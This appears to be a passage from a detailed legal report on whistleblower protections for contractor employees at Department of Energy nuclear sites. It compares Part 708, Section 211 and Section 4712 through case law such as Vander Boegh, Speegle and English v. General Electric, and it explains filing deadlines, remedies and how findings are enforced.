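The statute does not define "employee". The Labor Department includes former employees and job applicants, and sometimes people who work under the day-to-day control of a company that does not employ them directly. The Sixth Circuit disagreed about applicants in *Vander Boegh v. EnergySolutions* (2014). Gary Vander Boegh managed a landfill at DOE's uranium enrichment plant in Paducah, Kentucky, and reported environmental violations there. When DOE changed contractors in 2005, he applied to a new subcontractor, EnergySolutions, to keep his job, but it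 hired someone else. The court held that he could not sue because he had never worked for EnergySolutions.

This is a serious gap at DOE sites, where a new contractor can take over the work and choose which of the old staff to keep. The Employment Law Group's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*, a set of case notes by lawyers who represent whistleblowers, predicted that other circuits would probably not follow the ruling, partly because courts should defer to the Labor Department's reading of an ambiguous word. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so the prediction now looks less safe.

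### Which acts it protects

An employer may not punish an employee for any of the following:

- telling the employer about an alleged violation of the Energy Reorganization Act or the Atomic Energy Act
- refusing to do something that either act makes unlawful, after telling the employer what is wrong with it
- testifying before Congress, or in a federal or state proceeding, about either act
- starting a proceeding under the acts or to enforce their requirements, or being about to start one
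- testifying in such a proceeding, or being about to
- helping with such a proceeding, or with any other action that carries out the purposes of the acts

Every protected activity listed in Section 211 is tied to the Energy Reorganization Act or the Atomic Energy Act. Congress wrote the section to promote safety in the nuclear industry, so an employee who reports something unrelated to nuclear safety would need protection under another law or regulation.

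OSHA interprets the connection broadly, to include violations of regulations issued under the acts and conduct that the employee reasonably believes undermines nuclear safety. A technician who wrote up a ladder left in a high-radiation area was protected, even though a colleague had noticed it first. So was a machinist who told coworkers that parts for nuclear plants were defective, although tests later showed they were not.

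At DOE sites the connection extends to ordinary workplace hazards. OSHA's guide gives the example of an employee who reports electrical cords lying across an office floor. Section 211 would cover this complaint at a national laboratory, because DOE's Part 851 applies there. It would not cover the same complaint at a medical research center with an NRC license, because the NRC has no equivalent rule, and OSHA would investigate under the general workplace safety law. This is a broad reading of a nuclear safety statute, and OSHA's guide is not binding law. Some decisions have required a report to concern nuclear safety "definitively and specifically", especially under the last item on the list.

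The employee must also give enough detail for the employer to investigate. According to OSHA, a janitor who refuses to enter parts of a nuclear plant and will say only that it isn't safe is probably not protected. The employee need not cite a legal provision, though, and the report can be part of the employee's job. The review board settled the second point in *Vinnett v. Mitsubishi Power Systems*, rejecting the same kind of argument that Kiewit later made against Pack.

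Section 211 protects employees who report to their employer, a regulator or Congress. OSHA, citing a 2002 decision involving the University of California, says reports to the news media can also be protected if the information could lead federal regulators to investigate. An engineer who tells a newspaper about a leak may therefore have a claim under Section 211 but has none under Part 708.

Section 211, like Part 708, can protect a mistaken report if the employee honestly and reasonably believed it. New information can end that protection. OSHA gives the example of a worker who sees dust at a job site, learns that the previous shift wore masks, and refuses to continue without one. The law protects this refusal if the fear is genuine and reasonable and nobody explains why the work is safe. If a foreman then tests the air, finds no contamination and explains the result, the refusal stays protected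 only if the worker has good grounds for doubting the test.

### How a case proceeds

The employee has 180 days to complain to OSHA, twice the limit under Part 708. The period starts when the employee learns of the employer's decision, according to OSHA's 2018 fact sheet *Whistleblower Protection for Nuclear Industry Workers*. The employee or a representative can complain by telephone, whereas Part 708 requires a signed document. OSHA tells the employer about the complaint and sends copies to DOE and the NRC.

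Before OSHA can investigate, the employee must make a first showing, which lawyers call a prima facie case. This means alleging facts which suggest that:

- the employee did something the statute protects
- the employer knew or suspected it
- the employer then took adverse action
- the protected act contributed to that action

OSHA can interview the employee to fill in gaps. Its definition of adverse action includes anything that might dissuade a reasonable employee from speaking up, and its fact sheet lists threats and intimidation as well as dismissal. Pack's complaint about his manager's hostile email might have had a better chance under this definition than it did at DOE.

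The statute also forbids an investigation if the employer already shows, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway. In 1992, a member of Congress described the first showing as a way to reduce frivolous claims. If OSHA dismisses the complaint, the employee can still ask an administrative law judge for a hearing.

If the case continues, OSHA asks the employer for its account and investigates. If it finds reasonable cause to believe the employer retaliated, it issues a preliminary order for relief. Either side then has 30 days to object and request a hearing, and an objection suspends the order. If nobody objects, OSHA's findings become final and no court can review them.

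The administrative law judge considers the case afresh. The parties can demand documents from each other and call witnesses. OSHA does not usually take part, and its file does not automatically become evidence. An employee who won at the investigation stage must therefore prove the case again, probably against the employer's lawyers.

Either side can ask the Administrative Review Board to review the judge's decision, and the board can decline. The Secretary of Labor can choose to review the board's decision. After a final order, the losing side has 60 days to petition the federal court of appeals for the area where the retaliation allegedly occurred.

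Congress gave the Labor Department 90 days from the complaint to issue its order. This deadline is hardly realistic, because the statute allows 30 days for the investigation and gives the parties another 30 to object, which leaves a month for the exchange of evidence, the hearing and the decision. Carolyn Larry won her case against Detroit Edison before an administrative law judge in October 1986, but the Secretary of Labor did not order relief until June 1991.

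Since 2005, an employee has been able to file a new case in federal district court if the Department of Labor has not issued a final decision within a year of the complaint and the employee has not caused the delay in bad faith. The court considers the whole dispute afresh instead of reviewing what OSHA or the judge decided. The Ninth Circuit later held in *Tamosaitis v. URS*, a Hanford case, that a jury can hear claims for money damages brought this way. Part 708 has no equivalent rule, so Curtis Hall, the Hanford technician who waited 715 days for DOE's decision, could not have moved his complaint to court this way.

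Section 211 forbids DOE and the NRC to delay action on a substantial safety hazard because a retaliation case is pending. When deciding whether the hazard exists, the agencies must also ignore any finding that the employer did not retaliate.

### What a successful employee receives

The Secretary of Labor must order the employer to correct the violation and give the employee their old job back, with back pay and the same terms and privileges. If the employee asks, the Secretary must also make the employer pay the reasonable costs of bringing the complaint, including fees for lawyers and expert witnesses.

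The main remedies are the same under Part 708, but the Labor Department can also award compensatory damages, which can include money for harm such as emotional distress. OSHA's guide describes Part 708 relief as employment-related and does not list such damages. If an employee quickly finds another job at the same salary, back pay may be small, and compensatory damages could be most of the case's value.

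If the administrative law judge finds for the employee, the department must order reinstatement and back pay without waiting for the appeal to the review board. It can award compensatory damages only in the final order. Congress added this rule in 1992 after hearing about Larry's case.

The Secretary cannot order punitive damages, which punish the employer rather than compensate for harm. A federal court can award them only when an employer disobeys the Secretary's order and the Secretary sues to enforce it.

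### The "same decision" defense

In the "same decision" defense, an employer argues that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The review board explained this defense most fully in the long case of James Speegle, a painter at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama.

Speegle was a foreman for Stone & Webster, a contractor restarting one of the plant's reactors. In 2004 the company decided to certify apprentices to apply protective coatings in the torus, a ring-shaped chamber that is part of the reactor's containment. Speegle repeatedly objected that this was unsafe because apprentices lacked the experience. When managers announced at a meeting that they were going ahead, he loudly told his supervisor, in obscene terms, that management could shove the plan. By his own account, he may have added that the supervisor had just given away the painters' jobs. The company suspended him and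 then dismissed him for insubordination.

The first judge found that Speegle's safety complaints had not contributed to his dismissal. The review board reversed this, relying partly on a comparison with two coworkers whom the company had warned before dismissing them for insubordination. In 2012 the Eleventh Circuit sent the case back, according to Midpage's summary of the ruling, *Stone & Webster Construction, Inc. v. U.S. Department of Labor* (2012). The court held that the board should have asked whether substantial evidence supported the judge's findings, and that the two coworkers were not a fair comparison. The board then found again that the complaints had contributed, because it could not separate Speegle's outburst from the complaints, so the company had to rely on its defense.

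In April 2014 the board explained what the company had to prove, in a decision that the Department of Labor digest quotes at length. "Clear" evidence means an unambiguous explanation, and "convincing" evidence makes the employer's version highly probable. A good enough reason for dismissal does not suffice, because the question is what the employer would have done, and not what it could have done. Relevant evidence includes:

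- how soon the dismissal followed the misconduct
- the employee's work record
- the employer's written policies
- how it treated similar employees
- whether the punishment was in proportion to the offense

Most importantly, the board held that imagining the "absence" of the protected act meant also removing the facts connected with it. The judge had removed only Speegle's safety complaints. If the complaints had caused tension between Speegle and his managers, the judge had to picture the same meeting without that tension. The outburst might also have meant something different to managers who had never heard the complaints.

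Speegle lost under this test. The judge found that the painters were also angry about apprentices taking their work, so there would have been tension even if nobody had mentioned safety. He thought the outburst was about jobs, and he noted that the company had not punished Speegle or his colleagues for raising safety concerns earlier. In December 2014 a majority of the board upheld the decision but conceded that the company's case was not strong. The Employment Law Group's *ARB Affirms Dismissal of Standard-Setting Case* argues that the standard will still help later whistleblowers, because employers have to justify their decisions without relying on anything entangled with the protected act.

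The standard is demanding, and it is hard to see how the company met it. Speegle had a good work record, the company's policy did not define insubordination, and the judge found no comparable employee whom the company had dismissed for a single outburst. The board had asked for convincing evidence that the company would have dismissed a longtime employee over one remark, but it relied mostly on an inference about how angry Speegle would have been over the apprentices anyway.

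Employers do better when they can show that they treated the whistleblower's colleagues the same way. In *Smith v. Duke Energy Carolinas* (2015), a man who patrolled for fires at a nuclear plant discovered that a colleague had signed the patrol log for rounds she did not make. He did not tell managers until a week later, after she had accused him of harassment. The contractor that employed him dismissed him for the delay and also dismissed the two colleagues involved in the false entries. A divided board accepted the contractor's defense. One member objected that the contractor had dismissed him for telling the truth, since it knew of the delay only because he had reported the log.

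Research laboratories can use the defense too. In *Chen v. Dana-Farber Cancer Institute* (2011), a research fellow proved that reporting a radiation spill had contributed to her dismissal. She lost because she and her supervisor had fallen out over laboratory protocols before the spill, and the board found that he would have recommended dismissing her even if she had not reported it. Scientists often argue about protocols, so other laboratories could probably produce similar evidence.

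### Why state claims survive

An employee may also have a claim under state law, which can allow punitive damages. The Supreme Court allowed such a claim in *English v. General Electric Co.* (1990).

Vera English was a laboratory technician at General Electric's nuclear fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina. In February 1984 she complained to the company and the NRC that colleagues were not cleaning up radioactive spills. When nothing changed, she left a contaminated table as she had found it, marked the uranium with red tape, and showed her supervisor a few days later that it was still there. The company charged her with knowingly failing to clean up contamination. On May 15 it told her its decision was final, and on July 30 she lost her job because she had not found another post at the plant away from nuclear material.

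English complained to the Labor Department in August. An administrative law judge agreed that the company had retaliated, but the Secretary dismissed the complaint because she had missed the 30-day filing limit then in force. The limit is now 180 days, which her complaint would have met even counting from May 15.

English then sued for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She alleged that the company had removed her from the laboratory under guard, given her degrading work, kept her under constant surveillance, and isolated her from her colleagues even at lunch. The lower courts dismissed the claim, holding that it conflicted with the federal statute.

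The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, in an opinion available from FindLaw. The company argued that Congress had reserved the field of nuclear safety for federal law. The Court accepted that states cannot regulate radiological safety, but held that a state law falls within that field only if it has a direct and substantial effect on decisions about radiation safety levels. Making retaliation more expensive might affect those decisions, but the effect would not be direct enough. The justices added that, under the company's theory, a state could not prosecute an employer who hired thugs to beat up a whistleblower at work.

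The lower courts had found three specific conflicts, and the Court rejected each of them:

- The federal statute denies protection to employees who deliberately cause a safety violation. The Court replied that this limits only the federal remedy, and that in any case the administrative law judge had found that English was not such an employee.
- The statute does not generally allow punitive damages. The Court saw no reason why a state could not impose more liability than Congress had.
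- The statute set short deadlines so that regulators would hear about problems quickly, and employees with a state claim might not bother to file. The Court thought this argument had some force but was too speculative, since many whistleblowers have already complained to a regulator.

The Los Angeles Times' *Whistle-Blowers Still Can Sue, Justices Rule* reported that punitive damages were often the largest part of a successful state claim. Congress has since specified in Section 211 that the statute neither expands nor reduces an employee's other rights under federal or state law.

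The ruling does not guarantee that a state will offer a useful claim. English had also sued for wrongful discharge, but the district court held that North Carolina law gave her no such claim on those facts. Her surviving claim required her to show that the company's behavior was extreme and outrageous, a standard that many dismissals do not meet.

### An engineer with two reports

Suppose an engineer works for an indemnified contractor at a DOE laboratory. She finds that a shielding door no longer closes properly, so people in the corridor may be exposed to radiation. She also discovers that her supervisor has been charging DOE for hours nobody worked. She describes both problems in one email to the laboratory's director, who dismisses her three weeks later.

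Section 211 protects the employee's report about the door because she told her employer about a possible violation of DOE's radiation protection rule, 10 CFR Part 835. Her belief was reasonable even if a later survey finds that the radiation was within the limits. The section does not cover her report about the hours because the fraud, though it may be a crime, has nothing to do with the nuclear acts. OSHA would have to dismiss a complaint based on that report alone.

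The answer would change if the false hours were for radiation surveys that nobody carried out, because she would then be reporting missing safety checks as well as fraud. The review board similarly linked working hours to safety in 2006, when it protected a reactor worker who complained about excessive hours. The NRC limits those hours to prevent tired staff from making dangerous mistakes.

On the original facts, the engineer would have to show that the report about the door contributed to her dismissal, and the short gap between the two would help her. The contractor might reply that it would have dismissed her for the payroll accusation alone. In *Mourfield v. Frederick Plaas & Plaas*, a 2002 case under the Clean Air Act, the review board refused to require that an employer's other reason be lawful under every other statute. If the board applied the same reasoning to Section 211, the contractor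 could win by proving that it had retaliated against her for reporting fraud.

Few employers would want to prove that. In a Part 708 case, an employer making the same argument would be admitting a violation, because Part 708 also protects reports of fraud.

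## Other legal routes and the choice between them

The engineer who reported both a faulty shielding door and false timesheets could take her whole complaint to DOE's inspector general, the department's internal watchdog. A government-wide law, 41 U.S.C. 4712 (Section 4712), protects employees of most federal contractors and lets them go to a jury if the government is slow or rejects their complaint. Labor law, DOE's worker safety rule and state law can also help, though each has gaps at DOE sites. Employees have to choose carefully where to file first, because a complaint under one law can end a claim under another.

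### Section 4712

Congress created Section 4712 in January 2013 as a four-year pilot program. It took effect that July, and Congress made it permanent in December 2016, a few weeks before it would have expired.

The law protects an employee who discloses information that he or she reasonably believes is evidence of one of these:

- gross mismanagement of a federal contract or grant
- gross waste of federal funds
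- abuse of authority relating to a federal contract or grant
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety
- a violation of a law, rule or regulation related to a federal contract or grant

Section 4712's list resembles the one in Part 708, with some differences that could decide a case. Under Section 4712 a violation need not be substantial, but it must relate to a federal contract or grant. Part 708 expressly covers dangers to employees, while Section 4712 mentions only public health or safety. A technician who fears that a machine will injure a coworker would therefore do well to cite the safety rule it violates. Section 4712 also lacks Part 708's protection for refusing dangerous work.

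Section 4712 lists more outside recipients than Part 708 does. A comparison attached to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Department of Energy's Incorporation of 41 U.S.C. 4712 Enhanced Whistleblower Protections* (2019) includes members of Congress, inspectors general, GAO, law enforcement agencies, courts, grand juries, and federal employees who oversee the contract. Neither law lists journalists. Section 4712 covers fewer recipients inside the company, where the report must go to a manager or other employee whose job includes investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct. An inspector who tells only a foreman might therefore have a good claim under Part 708 but a doubtful one under Section 4712.

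The employee has three years to complain to the inspector general, compared with 90 days under Part 708. The inspector general then has 180 days to investigate and report, and can take up to 180 more if the employee agrees. There is no hearing. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the head of the agency must decide whether there is sufficient basis to conclude that the contractor retaliated (U.S. Code, 2016). At DOE sites the agency head is the Secretary of Energy, so the department's conflict of interest remains at this stage.

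If the Secretary denies relief, or has not issued an order within 210 days of the complaint, the employee can sue the contractor in federal district court. This period combines the inspector general's 180 days with the Secretary's 30. It is longer if the employee agreed to an extension. An employee who caused the delay in bad faith cannot use that delay as grounds to sue.

The court considers the dispute afresh. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main set of purchasing rules, either side can ask for a jury, and the employee must sue within two years of gaining the right to do so. The regulation also makes the inspector general's findings and any order denying relief admissible as evidence. An employee who loses at DOE can therefore try again in court, but the contractor can show the jury that federal investigators did not believe the claim.

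Section 4712 uses the same standards of proof as Part 708 and Section 211. A successful employee can get reinstatement, back pay, other compensatory damages and legal costs. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the current text, *Title 41, §4712*, employees cannot waive these rights, and the law does not apply to elements of the intelligence community.

Employees without lawyers may find the pilot program easier than Part 708, where they have to file motions and argue before a judge. GAO described one Part 708 complaint that DOE dismissed as too vague. The employee supplied more detail on appeal, but DOE treated it as a new version of events and rejected the appeal. Officials in the inspector general's office told GAO that an employee would not need legal help under the pilot program. That is plausible for the investigation, but an employee facing a large contractor in a jury trial would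 very likely need a lawyer.

### Getting the law into DOE's contracts

Congress phased in Section 4712 across contracts. Agencies had to include a clause on it in new contracts awarded after September 30, 2013, if the contracts were above a certain value, which was $250,000 by 2018. When an agency made a major modification to an older contract, it only had to make "best efforts", which Congress did not define, to add the clause.

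This was a significant limitation at DOE, whose contracts are large and often last for many years. GAO found that by April 2016, almost three years after the pilot began, DOE had added the clause to 19 of its 22 management and operating contracts, but none of five contractors at Hanford had it. The pilot then had nine months left, and DOE had not evaluated how widely it had implemented the program or whether the program solved any of the problems with Part 708.

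DOE had made considerable progress by 2019. Its Office of Inspector General examined 30 of the department's largest contracts, which made up 94 percent of the value of its active contracts, and found the clause in 28. Because the sample included only large contracts, the results do not show how often smaller ones included the clause.

The two exceptions were Bechtel National, which was building Hanford's waste treatment plant, and URS-CH2M Oak Ridge, which was cleaning up the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee. Both had won their contracts before the law took effect, and both refused the clause. They argued, among other things, that the law required the clause only in new contracts, that their employees already had whistleblower protection, and that adding the clause might increase costs. DOE officials said they could not insert it without the contractors' agreement.

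DOE probably had more bargaining power than this suggests. In 2016 it extended Bechtel's contract through 2022 and raised the cost by more than $3 billion. The two sides discussed the clause but left it out of the final agreement. At Oak Ridge, a DOE official asked the contractor to accept the clause before a four-year extension worth about $774 million. The contractor declined, and DOE did not raise it again when negotiating the extension. A company that wants a $3 billion contract change would probably accept a whistleblower clause if DOE insisted. The inspector general suggested only that DOE make best efforts again at the next major modification.

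Thousands of employees at the two companies and their subcontractors could still file complaints under Part 708, but they did not have Section 4712's longer deadline or its right to a jury trial.

### Labor law and the Oak Ridge landfill

United Cleanup Oak Ridge, which took over the Oak Ridge cleanup from URS-CH2M and also uses the initials UCOR, later lost a case under the National Labor Relations Act. That law protects private-sector employees who act together to improve their pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Lawyers call this concerted activity. An employee has six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), whose lawyers investigate it and prosecute the employer if they find merit.

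Patricia Sexton operated grounds equipment at the Oak Ridge landfills. On October 25, 2022, she and several coworkers met the company's chief executive to discuss promotions, unresponsive managers and safety. Sexton complained that the landfill had no water truck available to keep the dust down. She also criticized a program in which employees reported unsafe conditions on cards, because some hazards could not wait for the next review of the cards. She said she would keep working safely but would stop submitting the cards, which were voluntary, if managers did not fix the problems.

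Two days later the company gave her a last-chance written warning without interviewing her. She had not been disciplined before. In the warning, the company treated her remarks as a refusal to follow safety protocols and identify hazards.

On October 29, 2026, Administrative Law Judge Christal Key ruled that the warning was illegal, according to Bureaucracy Times' *DOE Celebrated Its Nuclear Cleanup Contractor's Safety Record* (2026). She found that UCOR had broken labor law by disciplining, transferring, suspending and eventually firing employees who had challenged management. Most of this happened between October 2022 and April 2023. She did not find that UCOR had falsified safety records, mishandled radioactive material or violated nuclear safety requirements. Nine days before the ruling, DOE had praised the company for more than 1.3 million safe work hours. The praise and the ruling could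 both be accurate, because hours without an injury are a poor measure of whether employees feel free to complain.

The judge's decision is not final. *United Cleanup Oak Ridge LLC*, the NLRB's docket for a companion case, shows that the decision went to the five-member Board the day she issued it, which is routine. Each side then normally has 28 days to file objections, called exceptions. The docket listed none by November 22, 2026. If nobody objects, the Board usually adopts the judge's order, as the NLRB (2026) did in August in a case against an aluminum company. If UCOR objects, the Board will review the decision, and the losing side can then appeal to a federal court of appeals.

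Labor law protects employees who raise a shared concern about their working conditions, even if the danger is not serious. Sexton and her coworkers were raising such a concern, so she did not have to show that the dust was a substantial and specific danger or that the missing truck broke a regulation. This could help employees with complaints like Curtis Hall's about the algae at Hanford, if they raise them with or for their colleagues.

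The same focus on working conditions leaves out many whistleblowers. An engineer acting alone who warns that a design could endanger people living near the site may not be engaged in concerted activity. The law also excludes supervisors and managers, so Addam Pack, the safety manager in Idaho, might not have qualified. Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports that in September 2026 the Board's Republican majority abandoned tests that had given workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity. James Speegle, the painter who lost his job after swearing at his supervisor, would now have a weaker argument under labor law.

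The process is not quick either. The first charge in the lead case is dated December 21, 2022, on the NLRB's docket. The judge's decision came 1,408 days later, nearly twice as long as Hall waited for his decision.

### The worker safety rule and the 2026 proposal

The Department of Energy's guide *Reporting Worker Safety and Health Concerns* explains that Part 851, DOE's worker safety rule, requires contractors to give employees a way to report safety concerns without fear of reprisal, and that employees can ask DOE's enforcement office to investigate a suspected violation. Employees can also refuse a task that they reasonably believe poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, if there is no time to report the hazard through normal channels.

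Part 851 has no procedure for an employee to win back a job or lost pay. DOE can penalize the contractor, but a dismissed employee still needs Part 708 or another law. The rule is mainly useful to a whistleblower as a standard to cite, as it was for Pack.

DOE's January 2026 proposal would relax that standard for contractors that build or operate nuclear facilities under its Office of Nuclear Energy. It followed a May 2025 executive order on advanced reactors. AIHA's *DOE Proposes Changes to Worker Health, Safety Regulations* (2026), a summary by an association of industrial hygienists, lists the main changes:

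- Contractors would no longer need some of the individual approvals of their safety programs.
- They would no longer have to meet particular editions of industry standards, including the 2015 standard on respirators and parts of a 2012 standard on welding.
- They would not need a "structured approach" to subjects such as construction safety and industrial hygiene.
- Appendix A of the rule, which sets requirements for each of these subjects, would become guidance for them but stay mandatory for other contractors.

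DOE called the standards overly conservative and said the appendix had forced contractors to write plans for hazards they did not have. It accepted comments until February 20.

The proposal could weaken whistleblowers' position, though it does not mention them. Suppose a hygienist on a reactor project reports that the contractor has no system for controlling dust. Under the current rule, she can say that the contractor violated Appendix A. If the appendix became guidance, ignoring it would not violate a regulation. Unless another rule applied, she would have to show a substantial and specific danger, which is harder. She could also join coworkers in reporting the problem and rely on labor law.

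### State law on federal land

In *English v. General Electric*, the Supreme Court allowed Vera English, a nuclear whistleblower at a privately owned plant, to sue under state law. Most DOE sites, however, are on federal land, where state law does not always apply.

The Constitution lets Congress take exclusive control of land, called a federal enclave, that the government acquires with the consent of the state legislature. State laws in force when the government took control generally still apply there, but later ones do not unless Congress allows them or the state kept the power to apply them when it gave up the land. Since 1940, the federal government has had to accept jurisdiction formally, so federal ownership alone does not create an enclave. A large site can include parcels with different legal histories.

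The federal enclave doctrine can defeat a claim for wrongful dismissal. In *Allison v. Boeing Laser Technical Services* (2012), the Tenth Circuit held that a former employee of a contractor at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico could not bring state employment claims, because the base had become an enclave in 1954, before the state's courts recognized those claims. The main campus of Sandia National Laboratories, which a contractor runs for DOE, is on the same base. An employee there could therefore have fewer rights under state law than someone doing the same job off the base.

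Congress has made an exception for workers' compensation, which insures people who are hurt or fall ill because of their work. States can apply their workers' compensation laws on federal land as they do elsewhere. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), the Supreme Court relied on this exception to let Ohio give an extra award to an injured worker at a DOE uranium plant because his employer had broken a state safety rule.

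In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Court limited the exception. Washington State had passed a law in 2018 that applied only to people who worked at Hanford for the federal government's contractors. Employees normally have to prove that their work caused a disease, but this law presumed that work at Hanford had caused certain cancers and other illnesses unless there was clear and convincing evidence to the contrary.

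The justices unanimously held that the law was unconstitutional. States may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it or its contractors unless Congress clearly agrees. The Court decided that Congress had allowed states to extend their ordinary compensation laws to federal land, but not to write harsher rules for federal projects alone. Washington had already replaced the law with one that also covered workers at other radioactive waste facilities. The Court decided the case anyway because money from claims under the old law was at stake.

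A state that wanted to protect whistleblowers at DOE sites would face the same obstacle, because it could not impose special duties on DOE's contractors without clear permission from Congress. A whistleblower law covering every employer in the state would not discriminate against those contractors, but it might still not apply in a federal enclave.

Even a valid state law may not help workers quickly if DOE contests each claim. *Nuclear Weapons Waste Made Workers Sick* (Giordano and Block, 2026) reports that Hanford workers have filed 102 new compensation claims since 2023 and that DOE did not recommend approving any of them. The department has spent nearly $12 million fighting claims since Washington passed the 2018 law. It has appealed more than 20 times in the case of Lonnie Rouse, a former Hanford worker who now needs round-the-clock care. These disputes concern illness, not retaliation,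 but a whistleblower who sues under state law could face an opponent with similar resources.

### How one complaint can end another

Employees can lose access to Part 708 more easily than to the other routes, because they cannot use it while pursuing a remedy for the same facts under Section 211, Section 4712, state law or another applicable law. The rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Duplicative actions under State or other law*, requires DOE to dismiss a Part 708 complaint even if the employee files the other one later.

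Ricky Ladd lost his Part 708 claim this way. He worked for Uranium Disposition Services, a DOE contractor at Paducah, Kentucky, and told the inspector general in October 2009 that the company was wasting money on overtime. The company fired him in May 2010, citing misconduct. He filed a Part 708 complaint in June and NLRB charges against the company and his union in August. In December, a local DOE manager dismissed the Part 708 complaint as frivolous.

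On appeal, the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals held in *Ricky Ladd* (2011) that Ladd's NLRB charges barred his complaint because they involved the same facts. It did not consider whether the manager had been right to dismiss the complaint. Ladd argued that the manager had known about the charges and had not objected, and that DOE's poor handling of his case had forced him to go elsewhere. The office rejected both arguments, saying that the manager's oversight could not change the rule and that Ladd had gone to the NLRB months before she dismissed his complaint.

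The bar depends on whether the two complaints rest on the same facts, and Ladd had admitted that his did. The result was harsh, because the NLRB enforces labor law and Ladd's complaint to DOE was that his employer had punished him for reporting waste to an inspector general. An employee who files a labor charge just to meet the six-month deadline may give up a Part 708 claim without realizing it.

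Under exceptions in the eCFR text, an employee can return to Part 708 if the other body dismisses the complaint for lack of jurisdiction, or if the inspector general makes an initial inquiry under the contractor whistleblower rules and decides not to pursue the case. The 90-day filing limit stops running during a dispute over another body's jurisdiction, but an employee whom the inspector general turns away after several months may need DOE to accept a late complaint. The rule's list of excluded complaints refers to section 708.15 for the exceptions, but that section now sets the filing deadline, and the exceptions are in section 708.16.

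Section 4712 has a narrower restriction. The inspector general need not investigate a complaint already addressed in another federal or state proceeding that the same employee started. An employee who loses under Part 708 therefore cannot count on the inspector general to investigate the same complaint, even if the three-year filing period is still open. An employee can usually pursue a Section 211 complaint alongside a state claim.

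Part 708 would cover both of the engineer's reports, about the door and the timesheets, and give her a hearing before an administrative judge. Section 4712 would probably cover both too, and could let her take her case to a jury after 210 days, as long as the laboratory's director counts as someone responsible for addressing misconduct. She could add a Section 211 complaint about the door within 180 days. The False Claims Act also forbids retaliation against people who try to stop fraud on the government, and it provides double back pay. Two Hanford contractors and their parent companies agreed to pay $125 million under that act in 2016. If she has a strong case and a lawyer, Section 4712 together with Section 211 looks better than Part 708. Without a lawyer, she might reasonably prefer to let the inspector general investigate first and decide about a lawsuit later.

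An employee should also consider what happens if she wins and the contractor refuses to comply. She can ask a federal court to enforce an order issued under Section 211 or Section 4712. Part 708 relies more on DOE's power as a customer. Under the Department of Energy's *Improper Business Practices and Personal Conflicts of Interest*, contract rules revised in May 2026, a contractor that refuses to comply may have to pay related costs itself or may lose its contract. Where the work concerns nuclear safety, DOE's enforcement rules in the eCFR also treat the ban on retaliation as a nuclear safety requirement, which DOE can enforce with penalties.

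| | Part 708 | Section 211 | Section 4712 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Substantial violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to employees or the public; fraud, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority; some refusals to work | Violations of the Energy Reorganization Act or the Atomic Energy Act; refusals to commit them | Violations of law related to a federal contract or grant; substantial and specific dangers to the public; gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority |
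| Recipient | Employer, higher-tier contractor, DOE official, member of Congress, other official overseeing the site | Employer, regulator, Congress; sometimes the news media, according to OSHA | Congress, inspector general, GAO, contract overseers, law enforcement, court or grand jury, company staff responsible for dealing with misconduct |
| Deadline | 90 days | 180 days | 3 years |
| Decision-maker | Office of Hearings and Appeals | Department of Labor; federal court if there is no final decision after a year | Secretary of Energy, after the inspector general investigates; federal court after a denial or 210 days without an order |
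| Jury | No | Yes, for money damages in federal court | Yes, if either side asks |
| Enforceability | DOE can refuse to pay costs or end the contract, and can impose penalties in nuclear safety cases | The Secretary of Labor or the employee can sue to enforce an order | DOE or the employee can sue to enforce an order |

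## How findings are enforced and who pays the legal bills

Of the three main routes, only Part 708 can leave an employee who wins with no way to make the contractor comply. DOE can penalize the contractor but does not have to. DOE usually reimburses contractors for fighting or settling whistleblower cases, while employees must pay for their own lawyers.

### Remedies under Part 708

Addam Pack, the safety manager in Idaho, proved in 2026 that Kiewit had retaliated against him, but the judge still had to decide what he would receive. Section 708.36 of the eCFR allows but does not require her to order reinstatement, preference for a transfer, back pay, or reimbursement of his reasonable costs, including fees for lawyers and expert witnesses. She can also order anything else necessary to end the violation and give him relief.

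A contractor can delay payment by appealing. The judge can order interim relief, including reinstatement but not money, until the director of the Office of Hearings and Appeals rules. An employee could therefore be back at work but still waiting for lost salary and owing legal fees. Under Section 211, by contrast, the Department of Labor must order back pay before the appeal to its review board. An employee who loses a Part 708 case cannot recover any costs.

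### When the contractor does not comply

Once a decision is final, the head of the DOE field office forwards it to the contractor. The Department of Energy Acquisition Regulation's *903.970 Remedies* requires a contractor that has retaliated to provide the relief ordered. If the contractor refuses, the contracting officer, who manages the contract for DOE, can disallow certain costs or terminate the contract for default. The contractor can challenge either step under the contract's disputes procedure.

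Terminating the contract is rarely a credible threat, because DOE would have to replace the company running a nuclear site over one employee's back pay. Disallowing the contractor's costs is more realistic, but the contracting officer decides whether to do it, and the employee has no say.

In December 1996, a DOE hearing officer found that a contractor, Maria Elena Torano Associates, had violated Part 708 by terminating C. Lawrence Cornett's employment, according to the Department of Energy's *Supplemental Order* (1997). DOE awarded Cornett $300,000, and he sued to make the department enforce the award. In *Cornett v. DOE* (1998), a federal district court dismissed the suit because Part 708 did not require DOE to take any enforcement action. The judge plainly disliked this result, calling the rule "a mere milquetoast of a regulation, essentially unenforceable in court" in a passage that GAO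 quotes, and warning that DOE might tolerate more retaliation than it claimed.

Under the version of Part 708 in that case, the head of the field office had to "take all necessary steps to implement the final decision". DOE dropped those words in 1999 and adopted the current procedure. GAO concluded in 2016 that the revision had not fixed the problem, because DOE could penalize a contractor for ignoring an order but did not have to, and employees still could not compel DOE to act. The revision may even have weakened employees' position, since they can no longer cite a duty to take all necessary steps.

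The 2019 version did not fix this. Section 708.38 still provides only that a refusal to comply "may result" in disallowed costs or termination. DOE could largely solve the problem by requiring contracting officers to withhold money until the contractor obeys.

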